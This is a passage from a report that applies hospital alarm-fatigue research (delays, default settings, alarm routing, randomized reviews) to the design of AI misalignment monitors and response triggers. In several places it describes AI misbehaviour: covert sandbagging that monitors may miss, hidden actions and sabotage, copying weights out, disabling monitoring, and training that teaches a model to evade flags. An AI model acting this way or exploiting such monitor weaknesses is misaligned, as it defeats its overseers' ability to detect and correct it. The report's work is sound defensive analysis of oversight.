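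That estimate's weak point is its assumption that the monitor would catch nearly all of them. Staff can only label transcripts that someone has already found, so the 21 may be easier to detect than the cases nobody noticed. When OpenAI removed the relevant type of misconduct from the monitor's instructions, the monitor graded fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as 3, though it graded 95% of them 2 or higher. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they could often miss a new type of misconduct. OpenAI said it was building further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower grades.

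Sensitivity is even harder to measure when a model is trying to hide its misconduct. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on purpose. The base rate is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the misconduct that every monitor and reviewer has missed.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the company sends each of its 1,009 flags to a second check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, the second check sends reviewers 8.1 of the nine real cases and ten of the 1,000 false ones. About 45% of the flags that reach reviewers are then real, up from 0.9%, but the company misses about two of the ten real cases instead of one.

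This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, which is doubtful. The 1,000 false flags are harmless sessions that one monitor has already misclassified as misconduct, and the second check may misclassify them for the same reasons. If it wrongly confirms 20% of them instead of 1%, reviewers get about 200 false flags along with the eight real ones, and the predictive value is only 4%.

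Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

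Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine judges were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar ability would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

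Choosing a model from another company may help, but probably not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These studies did not test monitors for misalignment, so developers should not use their exact figures in the calculation.

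A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. Blood pressure served this purpose in the UCSF audit because a loose ECG electrode does not affect it. Similarly, an AI company might compare the model's account of its work with a file-change log that the model cannot edit.

Two sources can share evidence without this being obvious. HealthITAnalytics reported that the first Epic model's accuracy was only about 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who treated the alert as a second opinion might therefore have been seeing a colleague's suspicion repeated.

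A developer can test for this by measuring the second check's false-positive rate on harmless sessions that the first monitor has flagged. A rate measured on ordinary sessions will probably be too low.

### How false firings add up across triggers

A developer that uses many triggers can get frequent false firings even if each trigger rarely fires falsely. Suppose it tests each new model against 20 independent triggers, and each trigger has a 5% chance of firing on a model that is fine. The chance that none fires on such a model is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false firing is about 64%. After five such models, at least one false firing is almost certain to have occurred.

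To bring the overall chance down to 5%, the developer would have to reduce each trigger's chance to about 0.26%. Limits that strict would probably miss more of the real problems. The developer could also repeat a test before acting on its result.

Real triggers would not be fully independent, since several might rely on the same monitor or the same tests. This would usually lower the chance of at least one false firing below 64%, but false firings would tend to come in groups. At UCSF, for example, one patient's heart condition repeatedly set off two kinds of alarm. If four triggers fire together, executives should check whether they rely on the same monitor or tests, because the four firings may amount to only one piece of evidence.

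The 5% and the number of triggers are invented. A developer could estimate its own figure by running all its proposed triggers on models it has already examined closely and counting how many set off at least one.

### When a mostly false alarm deserves a response

A firing that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *B* the net benefit of responding to a real case, and *C* the cost of responding needlessly. Responding is worthwhile on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

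*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

In the earlier invented example, the response costs $20 million and the harm is $4 billion. *B* is the harm minus the cost of the response, so this again gives a threshold of 0.5%. A flag with a 0.9% chance of being real exceeds that threshold even though it is almost certainly false.

If the company followed the formula literally, it would spend $20 million on each of 1,009 flags, or about $20 billion a month. That is less than the $36 billion of harm from the nine real cases, but it would be wasteful if a reviewer could settle each flag for $50. Reviewing all the flags would then cost about $50,000, and responding to the nine real ones would cost $180 million. The formula only compares one response with doing nothing, so the developer also has to ask whether a cheaper first step would reveal which flags are real.

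With nine real cases among 1,009 flags, having reviewers read every flag costs about $5,600 for each real case found. The review is worthwhile if finding a real case is worth more than that, which is almost certainly true for serious misconduct by a widely used model.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculated a similar break-even point from an experiment. The researchers inserted warnings into language models' step-by-step solutions, sometimes where the reasoning was sound. When they prompted the models to rethink sound reasoning, Llama still reached a correct answer only 53.4% of the time and Qwen 84.0%. Yet a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy overall. The break-even point varied considerably between models, so a false alarm rate that one system can tolerate may be harmful in another.

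For misalignment triggers, *B* is the hardest number to defend. If someone values the harm at $1 trillion instead of $4 billion, the threshold for a $20 million response falls from 0.5% to 0.002%, and almost any flag would justify taking the model out of service. Someone who thinks the behavior is harmless would never see a reason to do so. Nobody has measured the harm that a response to an early warning would prevent, so a developer should write down its estimates of *B* and *C* before the trigger first fires, when no release depends on them.

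### When people stop responding

The threshold formula treats each firing separately, but a needless response to one firing can make people less likely to respond to the next. In the laboratory, people answered fewer alarms when fewer of them were true. For a system that depends on a human response:

share of real events caught = sensitivity × chance that someone responds to a real firing

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of real events and staff respond to 95% of its firings, so they respond to 76% of real events. Engineers then loosen the monitor's threshold. It now detects 95% of real events, but it also produces so many more false firings that staff respond to only half of all firings. The share of real events that staff respond to falls to 48%.

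With the looser threshold, staff would have to respond to at least 80% of real firings to match the original 76%. A developer considering a more sensitive monitor can calculate this minimum in advance, then use planted test flags to check whether its reviewers stay above it.

The 95% and 50% figures are illustrative. No published study has measured how reviewers of AI flags respond as a monitor becomes less precise. In the closest measurement, Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, most testers missed the planted command. Reviewers whose whole job is to look for misconduct might do much better.

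The example also assumes that staff neglect real and false firings equally, but nurses in Philadelphia responded much faster to lethal heart rhythms than to other alarms. If AI reviewers could pick out serious flags as well as those nurses did, and still responded to 90% of the real ones, the looser threshold would raise the share of events caught to about 86%. They could do this only if something in the flag distinguished serious cases from trivial ones before they read the whole record.

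## Reducing the firings that need no action

To make a monitor's flags more credible, a developer has to remove a larger share of the needless firings than of the real ones. Hospitals have tried this by changing default settings, adding delays, requiring more than one sign of trouble, and fixing the few sources that cause most alarms.

### What before-and-after studies can show

In most of this research, a hospital counted its alarms, made a change and counted again. *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) found 17 studies of attempts to prevent or reduce alarm fatigue in intensive care. Only one was a randomized trial, and it tested training for nurses.

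According to the review, alarm fatigue fell in 12 of the 17 studies, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. The count of 12 may be too high, because seven of those studies measured possible causes of fatigue, such as noise or the number of alarms, rather than fatigue itself. The number of alarms rose in three of the 17 studies.

A before-and-after study can credit a change with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Hospitals tend to act when alarms are at their worst, and a very bad month is usually followed by a more ordinary one. A unit may also get new equipment or different patients at the same time, and projects that fail are probably less likely to be published in a journal. A large fall in the number of alarms is still believable, because the settings directly control when a monitor sounds. It is harder to show that nurses felt or responded better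 afterward. All eight studies that directly measured fatigue used questionnaires or surveys.

### Changing the default settings

Boston Medical Center set up a task force on alarms in October 2011. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) reports that the 28 monitored patients on the medical center's cardiology unit set off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about one every seven seconds.

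Many of these alarms were warnings, the level below a crisis alarm. A warning stopped sounding when the patient's reading returned to normal, even if nobody had looked. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) describes this as dangerous because warnings were the only alarms that came before some life-threatening rhythms. The hospital silenced the warnings that its clinicians considered insignificant and raised others to crisis level, which requires an immediate response. Nurses also adjusted the settings for individual patients.

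In a six-week pilot, the number of audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, or about one a minute, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*. The hospital's director of clinical engineering said that staff responded more because the remaining alarms "were all actionable". That is hard to take literally, because if the unit still had 28 monitored patients, each would have needed attention about 50 times a day. Still, the share of nurses who found the noise level acceptable rose from zero to 64%, America's Essential Hospitals reports.

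The hospital then made the changes on all its medical and surgical units, where alarms fell 60%, from 1 million a week to 400,000 (Fox News, 2015). A developer that improves its noisiest monitor first should likewise expect smaller gains from the others.

Hospitals can disagree about which alarms to make more urgent and which to silence. Boston moved accelerated ventricular rhythm to crisis level so that staff would see it as it happened. Drew and colleagues questioned this because patients tolerate the rhythm well. UCSF made the same alarm a silent message and expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the audible alarms the researchers had counted. A developer should work out what percentage of its flags come from a category before debating at length how to handle it.

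*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a project in a San Antonio intensive care unit that changed 17 alarm settings and gave every nurse extra training. Alarms fell by a third, from 88 per patient per day to 59, but the nurses' attitudes toward alarms barely changed. Half of the 24 nurses who completed both surveys still wanted more training on the monitors.

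The kinds of alarms that the project removed may explain this. Switching off several alarms for premature beats eliminated thousands of firings, but alarms for arterial pressure, the most common kind, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient per day. They made up 57% of the remaining alarms, so the nurses may have felt that little had changed. The unit had also moved to a new building with new monitors two and a half months earlier, so the effect of the settings is hard to isolate. Stirner and colleagues counted this project among the 12 with less alarm fatigue, even though the title of its paper calls the changes insufficient.

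An AI developer's defaults are the severity grades that its monitors assign and the response that each grade requires. To follow Boston's example, the developer would abolish any grade that reviewers have to read but can safely ignore. Suppose monitors for the invented concealment trigger raise 2,000 flags a month, of which 1,400 concern temporary files that a model left out of its summary, and four of the other 600 are real cases that matter. The developer moves the 1,400 to a log that nobody has to answer, so one in 150 of the remaining flags is real, up from one in 500. The developer also gives changes to files that a user has put off limits a higher grade, which pauses the agent until someone responds.

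A silenced category may later become important. UCSF had silenced alarms for premature beats, but Drew and colleagues worried about patients taking drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, because in these patients such beats may precede a lethal rhythm. Temporary files could also become important if agents began using them to pass messages, much as OpenAI's agents improvised a message board. Reviewers should read a random sample of the silent log every month, and the developer should reconsider each silenced category when it introduces a new model.

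### Adding a delay

A monitor with a delay sounds only if the problem lasts for a set time. In 2009 Görges and colleagues used 200 hours of observation in an intensive care unit at the University of Utah to estimate how much a delay could help. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) reports that observers recorded 1,214 alarms, with a median duration of 17 seconds. Staff acted on only 23% of them within five minutes. The researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have eliminated 51% of the others, and a 19-second delay 67%.

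The researchers also considered having the monitor recognize routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing an airway. Adding this to the 19-second delay would have raised the reduction only to about 71%, so the delay alone would have been nearly as effective as the much more complicated system. However, the researchers defined a needless alarm by what the staff did, so a delay could also remove some alarms that staff should have answered.

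Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration ran a larger simulation on the stored oxygen readings of 962 intensive care patients (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016, *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*). They compared an alarm that sounds after 15 seconds below 90% saturation with one that sounds after 25 seconds below 88%. The second produced 62% fewer alarms. The share of alarms that came from dips lasting less than a minute also fell from 71% to 27%, so the remaining alarms were more likely to be serious. The researchers warned that loosening the settings further would bring smaller and smaller gains and could slow the response to events that matter.

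The Mayo Clinic tested similar changes on real patients in its newborn intensive care unit. Before changing anything, three staff members watched 179 low-priority oxygen alarms. Of the 131 that stopped by themselves, 128 needed no intervention, but half of the 48 that staff silenced needed one. The team therefore set out to reduce only the alarms that stopped by themselves. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) reports the result of each step.

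| Step | Oxygen limits | Delay for low / high readings, seconds | Sensor | Alarms per patient per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90–95% | 10 / 10 | Old | 14 |
| 1 | 88–97% | 10 / 10 | Old | 10 |
| 2 | 88–97% | 10 / 10 | New | 8 |
| 3 | 88–97% | 20 / 10 | Old | 6 |
| 4 | 88–97% | 20 / 10 | New | 8 |
| 5 | 86–97% | 20 / 20 | New | 5 |

Making the changes in steps let the team see roughly what each one contributed. With the old sensor, wider limits cut the rate from 14 alarms an hour to 10, and a longer delay cut it to 6. The new sensor seemed to help in step 2 but not in step 4, so differences of two alarms an hour may be due to chance. If the team had made every change at once, it would probably have attributed some of the reduction to the new sensor.

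The Mayo staff, like the San Antonio nurses, did not report much less alarm fatigue. Before the project, 84% agreed that frequent alarms reduce trust and lead caregivers to ignore alarms or turn them off. Afterward, 91% agreed, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of staff who reported that parents were worried about slow responses did fall, from 51% to 32%.

A delay is easiest to justify when the condition has a minimum duration. An ST-segment change, for example, has to last at least a minute to suggest a poor blood supply to the heart. One 16-bed cardiac unit in the UCSF study had 6,196 ST-segment alarms in a month, and Drew and colleagues measured how long each one lasted.

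| Duration | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 4,981 | 80% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 673 | 11% |
| More than 60 seconds | 542 | 9% |

A one-minute delay would have cut these alarms from about 200 a day to 17. Most of the short alarms were abrupt spikes. The same researchers had found earlier that the most common cause of false ST-segment alarms is a patient changing position.

Ventricular tachycardia needs a much shorter delay. Waiting ten seconds would have eliminated 85% of the true alarms that the researchers timed, but waiting 30 would have alerted the staff half a minute late in each of the 12 life-threatening episodes. The delay should therefore depend on how quickly the condition causes harm as well as on how many alarms it would remove. Pierson suggested that alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing should sound immediately.

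The concealment trigger already has a kind of delay, because it waits for three confirmed cases in 30 days. That is reasonable for misleading summaries, but some events should fire a trigger the first time they happen. Waiting for a second case would be too late if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, and a second case may go unseen if the model has switched off its monitoring. These examples are inferences from what a delay does, not findings from AI companies, but OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which pauses work when a report is unresolved, follows similar reasoning.

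The list of exceptions has to be short, since a developer that exempts 30 kinds of event will get most of its original alarms back. In less clear cases, the developer can start with a small, reversible step, such as briefly withdrawing an agent's access to training data, to give reviewers time to check the flag.

### Repeating a test before acting

Developers can often rerun the situation that raised a flag, which hospitals cannot do. Suppose a monitor flags a model for appearing to deceive a user in a test. The flag may reflect a real tendency, or it may be an artifact, such as a misreading by the monitor. The developer reruns the test three times and acts only if the behavior appears in at least two of the reruns.

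If the behavior appears in each rerun with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes is:

chance of at least two in three = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If real behavior recurs in 60% of reruns and artifacts recur in 10%, a real case has a 64.8% chance of passing and an artifact has a 2.8% chance. The rule removes about 97% of artifacts, but it also loses about 35% of real cases.

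The next table applies several such rules to 100 firings, ten of them real.

| Behavior must recur in | Real cases kept | Artifacts kept | Firings left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rerun required | 100% | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| One of three reruns | 94% | 27% | 34 | 28% |
| Two of three | 65% | 3% | 9 | 72% |
| Two of five | 91% | 8% | 16 | 55% |
| Three of five | 68% | 1% | 8 | 90% |

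Losing a third of the real cases is a serious drawback for a trigger meant to give early warning. Requiring two of five reruns keeps 91% of the real cases and still removes 92% of the artifacts, but it takes two more runs. That is probably the better choice if a person will review the remaining firings. If every firing takes a model out of service, the developer may prefer three of five.

The 60% and 10% are invented. A developer could estimate its own rates by rerunning cases that reviewers have settled. It should also check whether the artifacts vary from run to run. A broken test produces the same error every time, so its artifacts would pass any of these rules. In the worked audit, the coding test's log was missing the model's messages, so honest behavior would have looked like concealment in every rerun.

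The rule works worst for behavior that is rare but serious. If a model sabotages its user's work in 5% of reruns, the sabotage has only a 0.7% chance of appearing in at least two of three reruns, so the developer will almost certainly dismiss the original flag. But if users put the model in that situation 100,000 times a month, it will sabotage their work about 5,000 times. For the most serious kinds of misconduct, one well-documented case should be enough to uphold the flag, and developers should use reruns only to estimate how often the misconduct happens.

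### Requiring more than one sign

Some monitors sound only when two or more conditions hold at the same time. Stanford combined this method with delays in a children's intensive care unit and a cardiac unit. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median number of alarms per monitored patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit. The reductions persisted two years later, so a chance short-term drop is an unlikely explanation. Nurses said they were better able to respond, but families did not report that patients slept better. Because Stanford introduced the delays and the conditions together, its results can't show how much each contributed.

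In the UCSF recordings, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven ECG views in 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart and 94% of false alarms for a pause. Monitors could have avoided most of these alarms by checking every view they already had before sounding. Drew and colleagues also recommended that an ST-segment alarm require both a change in two neighboring views and a one-minute delay.

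Such changes don't always work as planned. The San Antonio unit set its monitors to check another source for a pulse when the ECG seemed to show a stopped heart, which should have reduced false alarms. But alarms for a stopped heart rose from 323 in the ten weeks before the project to 565 in the ten weeks after it. The counts alone don't show whether the patients were sicker or the setting didn't help.

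Several minor signs can also add up to a serious one. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022), a review of 69 publications, describes one research group's work on SuperAlarm patterns, which are combinations of alarms that are common before an emergency call for resuscitation and rare in other patients. Later versions also include laboratory results and the timing of each alarm. A hospital that stopped recording minor alarms would lose the information this method needs, so it is safer to silence them than to delete them.

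An AI company could make its concealment trigger less sensitive to trivia by counting a hidden action only if it had an effect that outlasted the session or touched something off limits. In the worked audit, this could have excluded the ten real but harmless cases, such as a model not mentioning a deleted temporary file in its summary.

Serious misconduct may not meet the second condition. A model could copy a customer's list of passwords into a message and send it to another agent without changing any files. If nobody had marked that list off limits, the trigger would not fire, even though the monitor had flagged the case. A developer should write down several ways a model could do serious harm without meeting each new condition, then stage them to see whether another trigger would fire.

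A developer could also look for patterns like SuperAlarm's, such as an agent hiding an action, searching for its monitoring settings and asking for unusual permissions in the same week. The hospital researchers could learn from real emergencies, but a developer may have no confirmed catastrophe of the relevant kind and would have to choose patterns by reasoning about what might precede one.

### Machine learning and unreliable labels

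Training a computer to identify which alarms need action would be simpler. In the master's thesis *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit*, van de Ruit (2025) tried this with data from 26 children at a hospital in Rotterdam. The models used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the minutes before each alarm.

The best of the four kinds of model did little better than chance. With three minutes of data, it typically recognized 42% of actionable alarms and correctly rejected 60% of the others. About 13% of all alarms were actionable. If the hospital had let through only the alarms that the model chose, that share would have risen to about 14%, and the hospital would have missed more than half of the actionable alarms.

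van de Ruit blamed the labels above all. The thesis generally treated an alarm as actionable if the child's record showed an intervention within the next 30 minutes, which is unreliable for the same reasons as the automatic labels at the Charité. The sample was also small, and the models knew nothing about the child's diagnosis or what was happening in the room. In interviews, nurses said they relied heavily on that kind of context. They also warned that a cluster of nonactionable alarms could be an early sign of trouble, so a program that hid them all could delay the nurses' response.

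One small thesis can't show that the task is impossible. However, none of the 69 publications reviewed in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* described a system that sorted alarms by whether they needed action. Most tried to detect technically false alarms instead. The reviewers suspected that researchers lacked suitable data. Van de Ruit suggested starting with a narrow problem, such as drops in oxygen.

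AI developers have far more computing power and much better models, but they could easily repeat the mistake with the labels. If a developer trains a filter on its reviewers' past decisions, and those reviewers closed concealment cases as "known behavior", the filter will learn to discard such cases, and will do so faster and more consistently than the reviewers did. The training labels should come from an audit in which people examined the evidence afresh. The developer should also run the filter silently at first, so that reviewers still see everything it would have removed.

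### Fixing the sources that fire most

A few patients usually produce most of the alarms. In the simulation by Lansdowne and colleagues, 10% of patients accounted for 57% of oxygen alarms at the strictest of the four settings they examined in detail. The loosest setting produced far fewer alarms, and the top 10% of patients accounted for 82% of them. Better defaults therefore make it easier to see which patients need individual attention. The patients in this group changed over time, since few had high alarm rates throughout their stay.

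One of the few randomized studies of alarm reduction tested reviews of individual patients' monitoring. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia paired eight hospital units and flipped a coin to decide which unit in each pair would hold the reviews. On weekdays, they gave the charge nurse a sheet listing up to four patients who had set off at least 20 high-priority alarms in the previous four hours. Doctors and nurses discussed these patients at the unit's regular safety meeting and could agree to change how the patients were monitored.

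In the 24 hours after a meeting, alarms fell by 135 per patient per day among patients whose alarms the staff had discussed, and by 38 among comparable patients whom they had not discussed. The procedure therefore seemed to remove about 97 alarms per patient per day (95% confidence interval 52 to 138). A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the whole fall of 135 to the meetings, even though part of it would have happened anyway.

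But the alarm rates of whole units did not fall. The researchers explained why with an example of a unit with 20 patients, each of whom sets off 60 alarms a day, for a total of 1,200. The staff discussed an average of 0.85 patients per unit per day and changed the monitoring of about 60% of them. Each of those patients then had about 119 fewer alarms a day than comparable patients on the other units:

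0.85 × 0.60 × 119 ≈ 61 fewer alarms a day

That is only 5% of 1,200, and new patients with high alarm rates kept arriving. The researchers advised hospitals to start with changes that need no daily effort, such as new defaults and delays, and then hold meetings about the patients who still have many alarms.

Software can identify the patients with the most alarms without a meeting. At a Yale hospital, the monitor displayed a suggestion to adjust its limits after a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or when a reading had been outside its limits for more than 20% of that time. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, found that the targeted alarms fell by only 4.7%, and oxygen alarms hardly at all. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay, which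 may have left less room for improvement. Lehet, Lopez and colleagues had more encouraging results on four units where nurses received a phone notice about any patient with more alarms than the unit's average. The total time that alarms sounded fell significantly.

An AI developer that fixes its noisiest source of flags each week may achieve little if teams launch ten new tests in the same week, just as new patients kept arriving in Philadelphia. The developer could require every new test to run silently for a few days before its flags reach reviewers. If a test raised 500 flags on a model already known to behave well, its owner would have to fix the test before reviewers received any flags from it.

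The most common change in the Philadelphia procedure, stopping monitoring altogether, does not transfer well to AI agents. It made up 32% of the changes the staff agreed on, and many of these children had recovered enough not to need monitoring. An agent that keeps setting off its monitor has not recovered in any similar sense, so a developer should switch off the monitor only if the agent has lost the access that made monitoring necessary.

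### Grouping flags that share a cause

A faulty test can produce thousands of flags before anyone repairs it. The developer can group them into a single case with a count, so that reviewers make one decision instead of one per flag. The flags should share a technical cause, such as a missing log or a misread command, and not just similar behavior. Fifty separate lies to 50 users are not duplicates, and grouping them could turn "known behavior" into an official category.

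Reading a sample of a group can miss the real cases in it. If three of the 3,000 flags are real and a reviewer reads five at random, the chance of seeing even one real case is about 0.5%. Repairing the test and rerunning the monitor on all 3,000 sessions, as in the worked audit, is much safer because the three real flags should remain. The group should stay open until someone has done this, and any flag with the highest severity grade should go to a reviewer separately.

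### Training away the flagged behavior

A developer could also reduce flags by training the model not to do whatever sets them off. Unlike the other methods, this changes the model instead of the trigger. If it works, the model is safer and the trigger rightly stops firing. But the trigger will also stop firing if the model learns only to avoid detection.

Suppose a model hides an action in 100 sessions a month and the monitor flags 80 of them. The developer penalizes the model in training for every flag, and the next month the monitor flags only eight. The model may now hide an action in only ten sessions a month, with the monitor still catching 80% of them. Or it may still do so in 100, but in ways that the monitor catches only 8% of the time. The number of flags is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which has happened.

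A treatment can suppress a sign of disease and still harm the patient. Before the 1989 trial linked the drugs for premature heartbeats to more deaths, a ward that judged them by how many alarms they prevented might have thought the treatment was going well.

Training is less likely to hide the problem if it addresses the cause. An investigation might find that the model received higher scores for reports that mentioned no errors, and so learned to omit them. Correcting the scores would remove an incentive to hide errors, while penalizing the model for each flag would leave that incentive in place and add one to hide errors better.

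If a developer never trained against misconduct, users would be left with a model that the developer knew was misleading them. A reasonable compromise is to keep at least one check entirely out of training, such as the comparison with a file-change log that the model cannot edit. If the monitor's flags fall by 90% after training but the comparison finds only 10% fewer hidden actions, the model has mostly learned to avoid the monitor's flags.

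## Deciding who must respond and who may change the settings

A trigger that seldom fires needlessly can still fail if no specific person has to act on it. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know whether she is responsible for answering it and what to do. If she knows neither, she will probably wait, and if nothing bad happens, she will be more likely to wait next time, so people can learn to ignore even an accurate alarm.

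### Why an alarm needs an owner

Some hospital alarms go to several people at once, which leaves it unclear who is responsible, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's *Aviation industry safety advances can improve hospital alarm design* (2021). In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, a survey of a transplant cardiac unit, one nurse described watching several colleagues at the desk listen to alarms without responding. Nurses there also complained that the unit had no policy for managing alarms. For *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers in Beijing. Some attributed a quick response to a colleague's sense of responsibility, and one said that some people simply turn alarms off.

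Sending an alarm to more people can make a response less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse who knows an alarm is hers answers it 90% of the time. The hospital then sends the same alarm to five nurses, and each answers only 30% of the time because she expects someone else to go. If they decide independently, the chance that anyone answers is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, which is lower than with one nurse even though the alarm now interrupts five people.

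The person responsible for an alarm may also have no way to reach anyone else. Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, discuss the death of a 78-year-old woman whose heart was being monitored by a technician in another part of the hospital. He saw her heart slowing and phoned her unit, but her nurse was busy with another patient and the unit put him on hold. While he waited, her heart stopped. He called again and nobody answered, and he wondered whether the staff were already with her or the reading was wrong. Sandau and Funk concluded that hospitals need a procedure that names a backup and alerts other staff, such as a rapid response team, when the patient's nurse is unavailable.

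### What the Joint Commission requires

Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's alarm requirements for hospitals have been in standard NPG.01.05.01 of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). The standard has two elements. In the first, the hospital identifies the most important alarm signals to manage, based on:

- input from medical staff and clinical departments
- the risk to patients if nobody attends to the signal or if it malfunctions
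- whether specific signals are needed or unnecessarily add to noise and alarm fatigue
- the potential for harm, judged from the hospital's own incident history
- published best practices and guidelines

In the second element, the hospital establishes policies and procedures for those alarms, and it must document them. They have to address at least:

- clinically appropriate settings
- when staff can disable alarm signals
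- when staff can change alarm parameters, such as limits
- who has the authority to set parameters
- who has the authority to change parameters
- who has the authority to set parameters to "off"
- monitoring and responding to alarm signals
- checking individual signals for accurate settings, proper operation and detectability

Three of these eight items concern authority over the settings. The standard leaves it to hospital policy to determine who must respond to an alarm and how fast. The same document is stricter about critical test results. A hospital's written procedures must state who reports them, to whom, and how soon, and the hospital must evaluate whether the reports are timely.

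In *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* (Bernstein, 2026), a Joint Commission surveyor explains that surveyors require the performance goals for medical equipment even though these goals do not come from the federal conditions for hospitals. The same is presumably true of the alarm standard.

An AI developer could copy the second list almost unchanged, replacing alarm signals with triggers. It should also borrow the names and time limits from the rule on test results, because a policy that reads only "staff will respond promptly" would not have helped the technician on hold.

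### How hospitals route alarms

Many hospitals send alarms to the phones or pagers that staff carry. Software between the monitor and these devices controls which alarms are sent, to whom and after what delay. Jacques, a clinical engineer, gives four examples in *Approaches to Clinical Alarm Management* (2017).

| Alarm | Who gets it first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate of 224, over a limit of 200 | The patient's nurse, at once | She is gowned in another patient's room and declines it, so it goes to the charge nurse, who runs the unit |
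| Oxygen of 88%, under a limit of 90% | Nobody for 30 seconds | The reading recovers, so the software sends nothing |
| Loose electrodes | A care assistant, after 30 seconds | She does not respond, so it goes to the nurse a minute later |
| Asystole | The nurse and the charge nurse, at once | Either can act |

Who receives an alarm depends on the skill needed as well as the urgency, since an assistant can reattach an electrode. Jacques warns that a single charge nurse may be unable to handle every alarm that others decline. Some hospitals have no automatic escalation and rely on staff remembering to transfer their alarms to a colleague when they are busy. In the Dutch newborn unit that Joshi and colleagues studied, 52% of nurses wanted their alarms to go to a "buddy" nurse while they were occupied, but they rarely told the buddy when they started caring for a patient.

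Sending alarms to phones can also add interruptions. The Children's Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Project Aims to Reduce Alarm Fatigue in the NICU* (2019) reports that observers followed 28 patients in a newborn intensive care unit and judged 82% of the alarms nurses experienced to be nuisance alarms. Without a delay, the system would have sent those to the nurses' phones as well. But unlike a one-way pager, a phone lets the recipient reply, so the sender learns whether anyone has the message. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that replacing pagers with two-way devices raised the share of completed exchanges from as low as 19% to as high as 100%.

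Other hospitals have a person screen alerts before they reach the nurse. *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where two trained medical assistants watch the heart monitors of all patients outside intensive care. A watcher has 15 seconds to stop an alert for a suspected lethal rhythm, 30 seconds for an extreme heart rate, and 60 seconds for a loose electrode or low battery. If the watcher lets the alert through or runs out of time, the system texts the patient's nurse. If the nurse does not acknowledge it within the same limit, the alert goes to the unit's charge nurse and then to the charge nurse at the monitoring station.

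In two months the system generated 20,775 alerts, and the watchers stopped 87% of them. Nurses received about 45 messages a day instead of 341. The two watchers together cost about $800 a day, or less than $3 for each alert they stopped.

Nobody checked whether the watchers were right each time, and the researchers did not look for harm. But none of the 6,954 alerts for suspected lethal rhythms led to a call for the resuscitation team. About 1,800 of those alerts reached nurses, making up nearly two-thirds of the messages they received. Some messages were sent only because a watcher ran out of time, so a message did not mean that anyone had judged the alert to be real. An AI company with a similar first line of reviewers should mark each flag it passes on as "reviewer suspects misconduct" or "nobody looked in time".

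Watchers can have too many patients to monitor. Sandau and Funk cite a study in which watchers responsible for more than 40 patients took significantly longer to recognize serious rhythms. The two watchers at Bayview averaged about 33 patients each, but would have had 48 each if every monitor had been in use.

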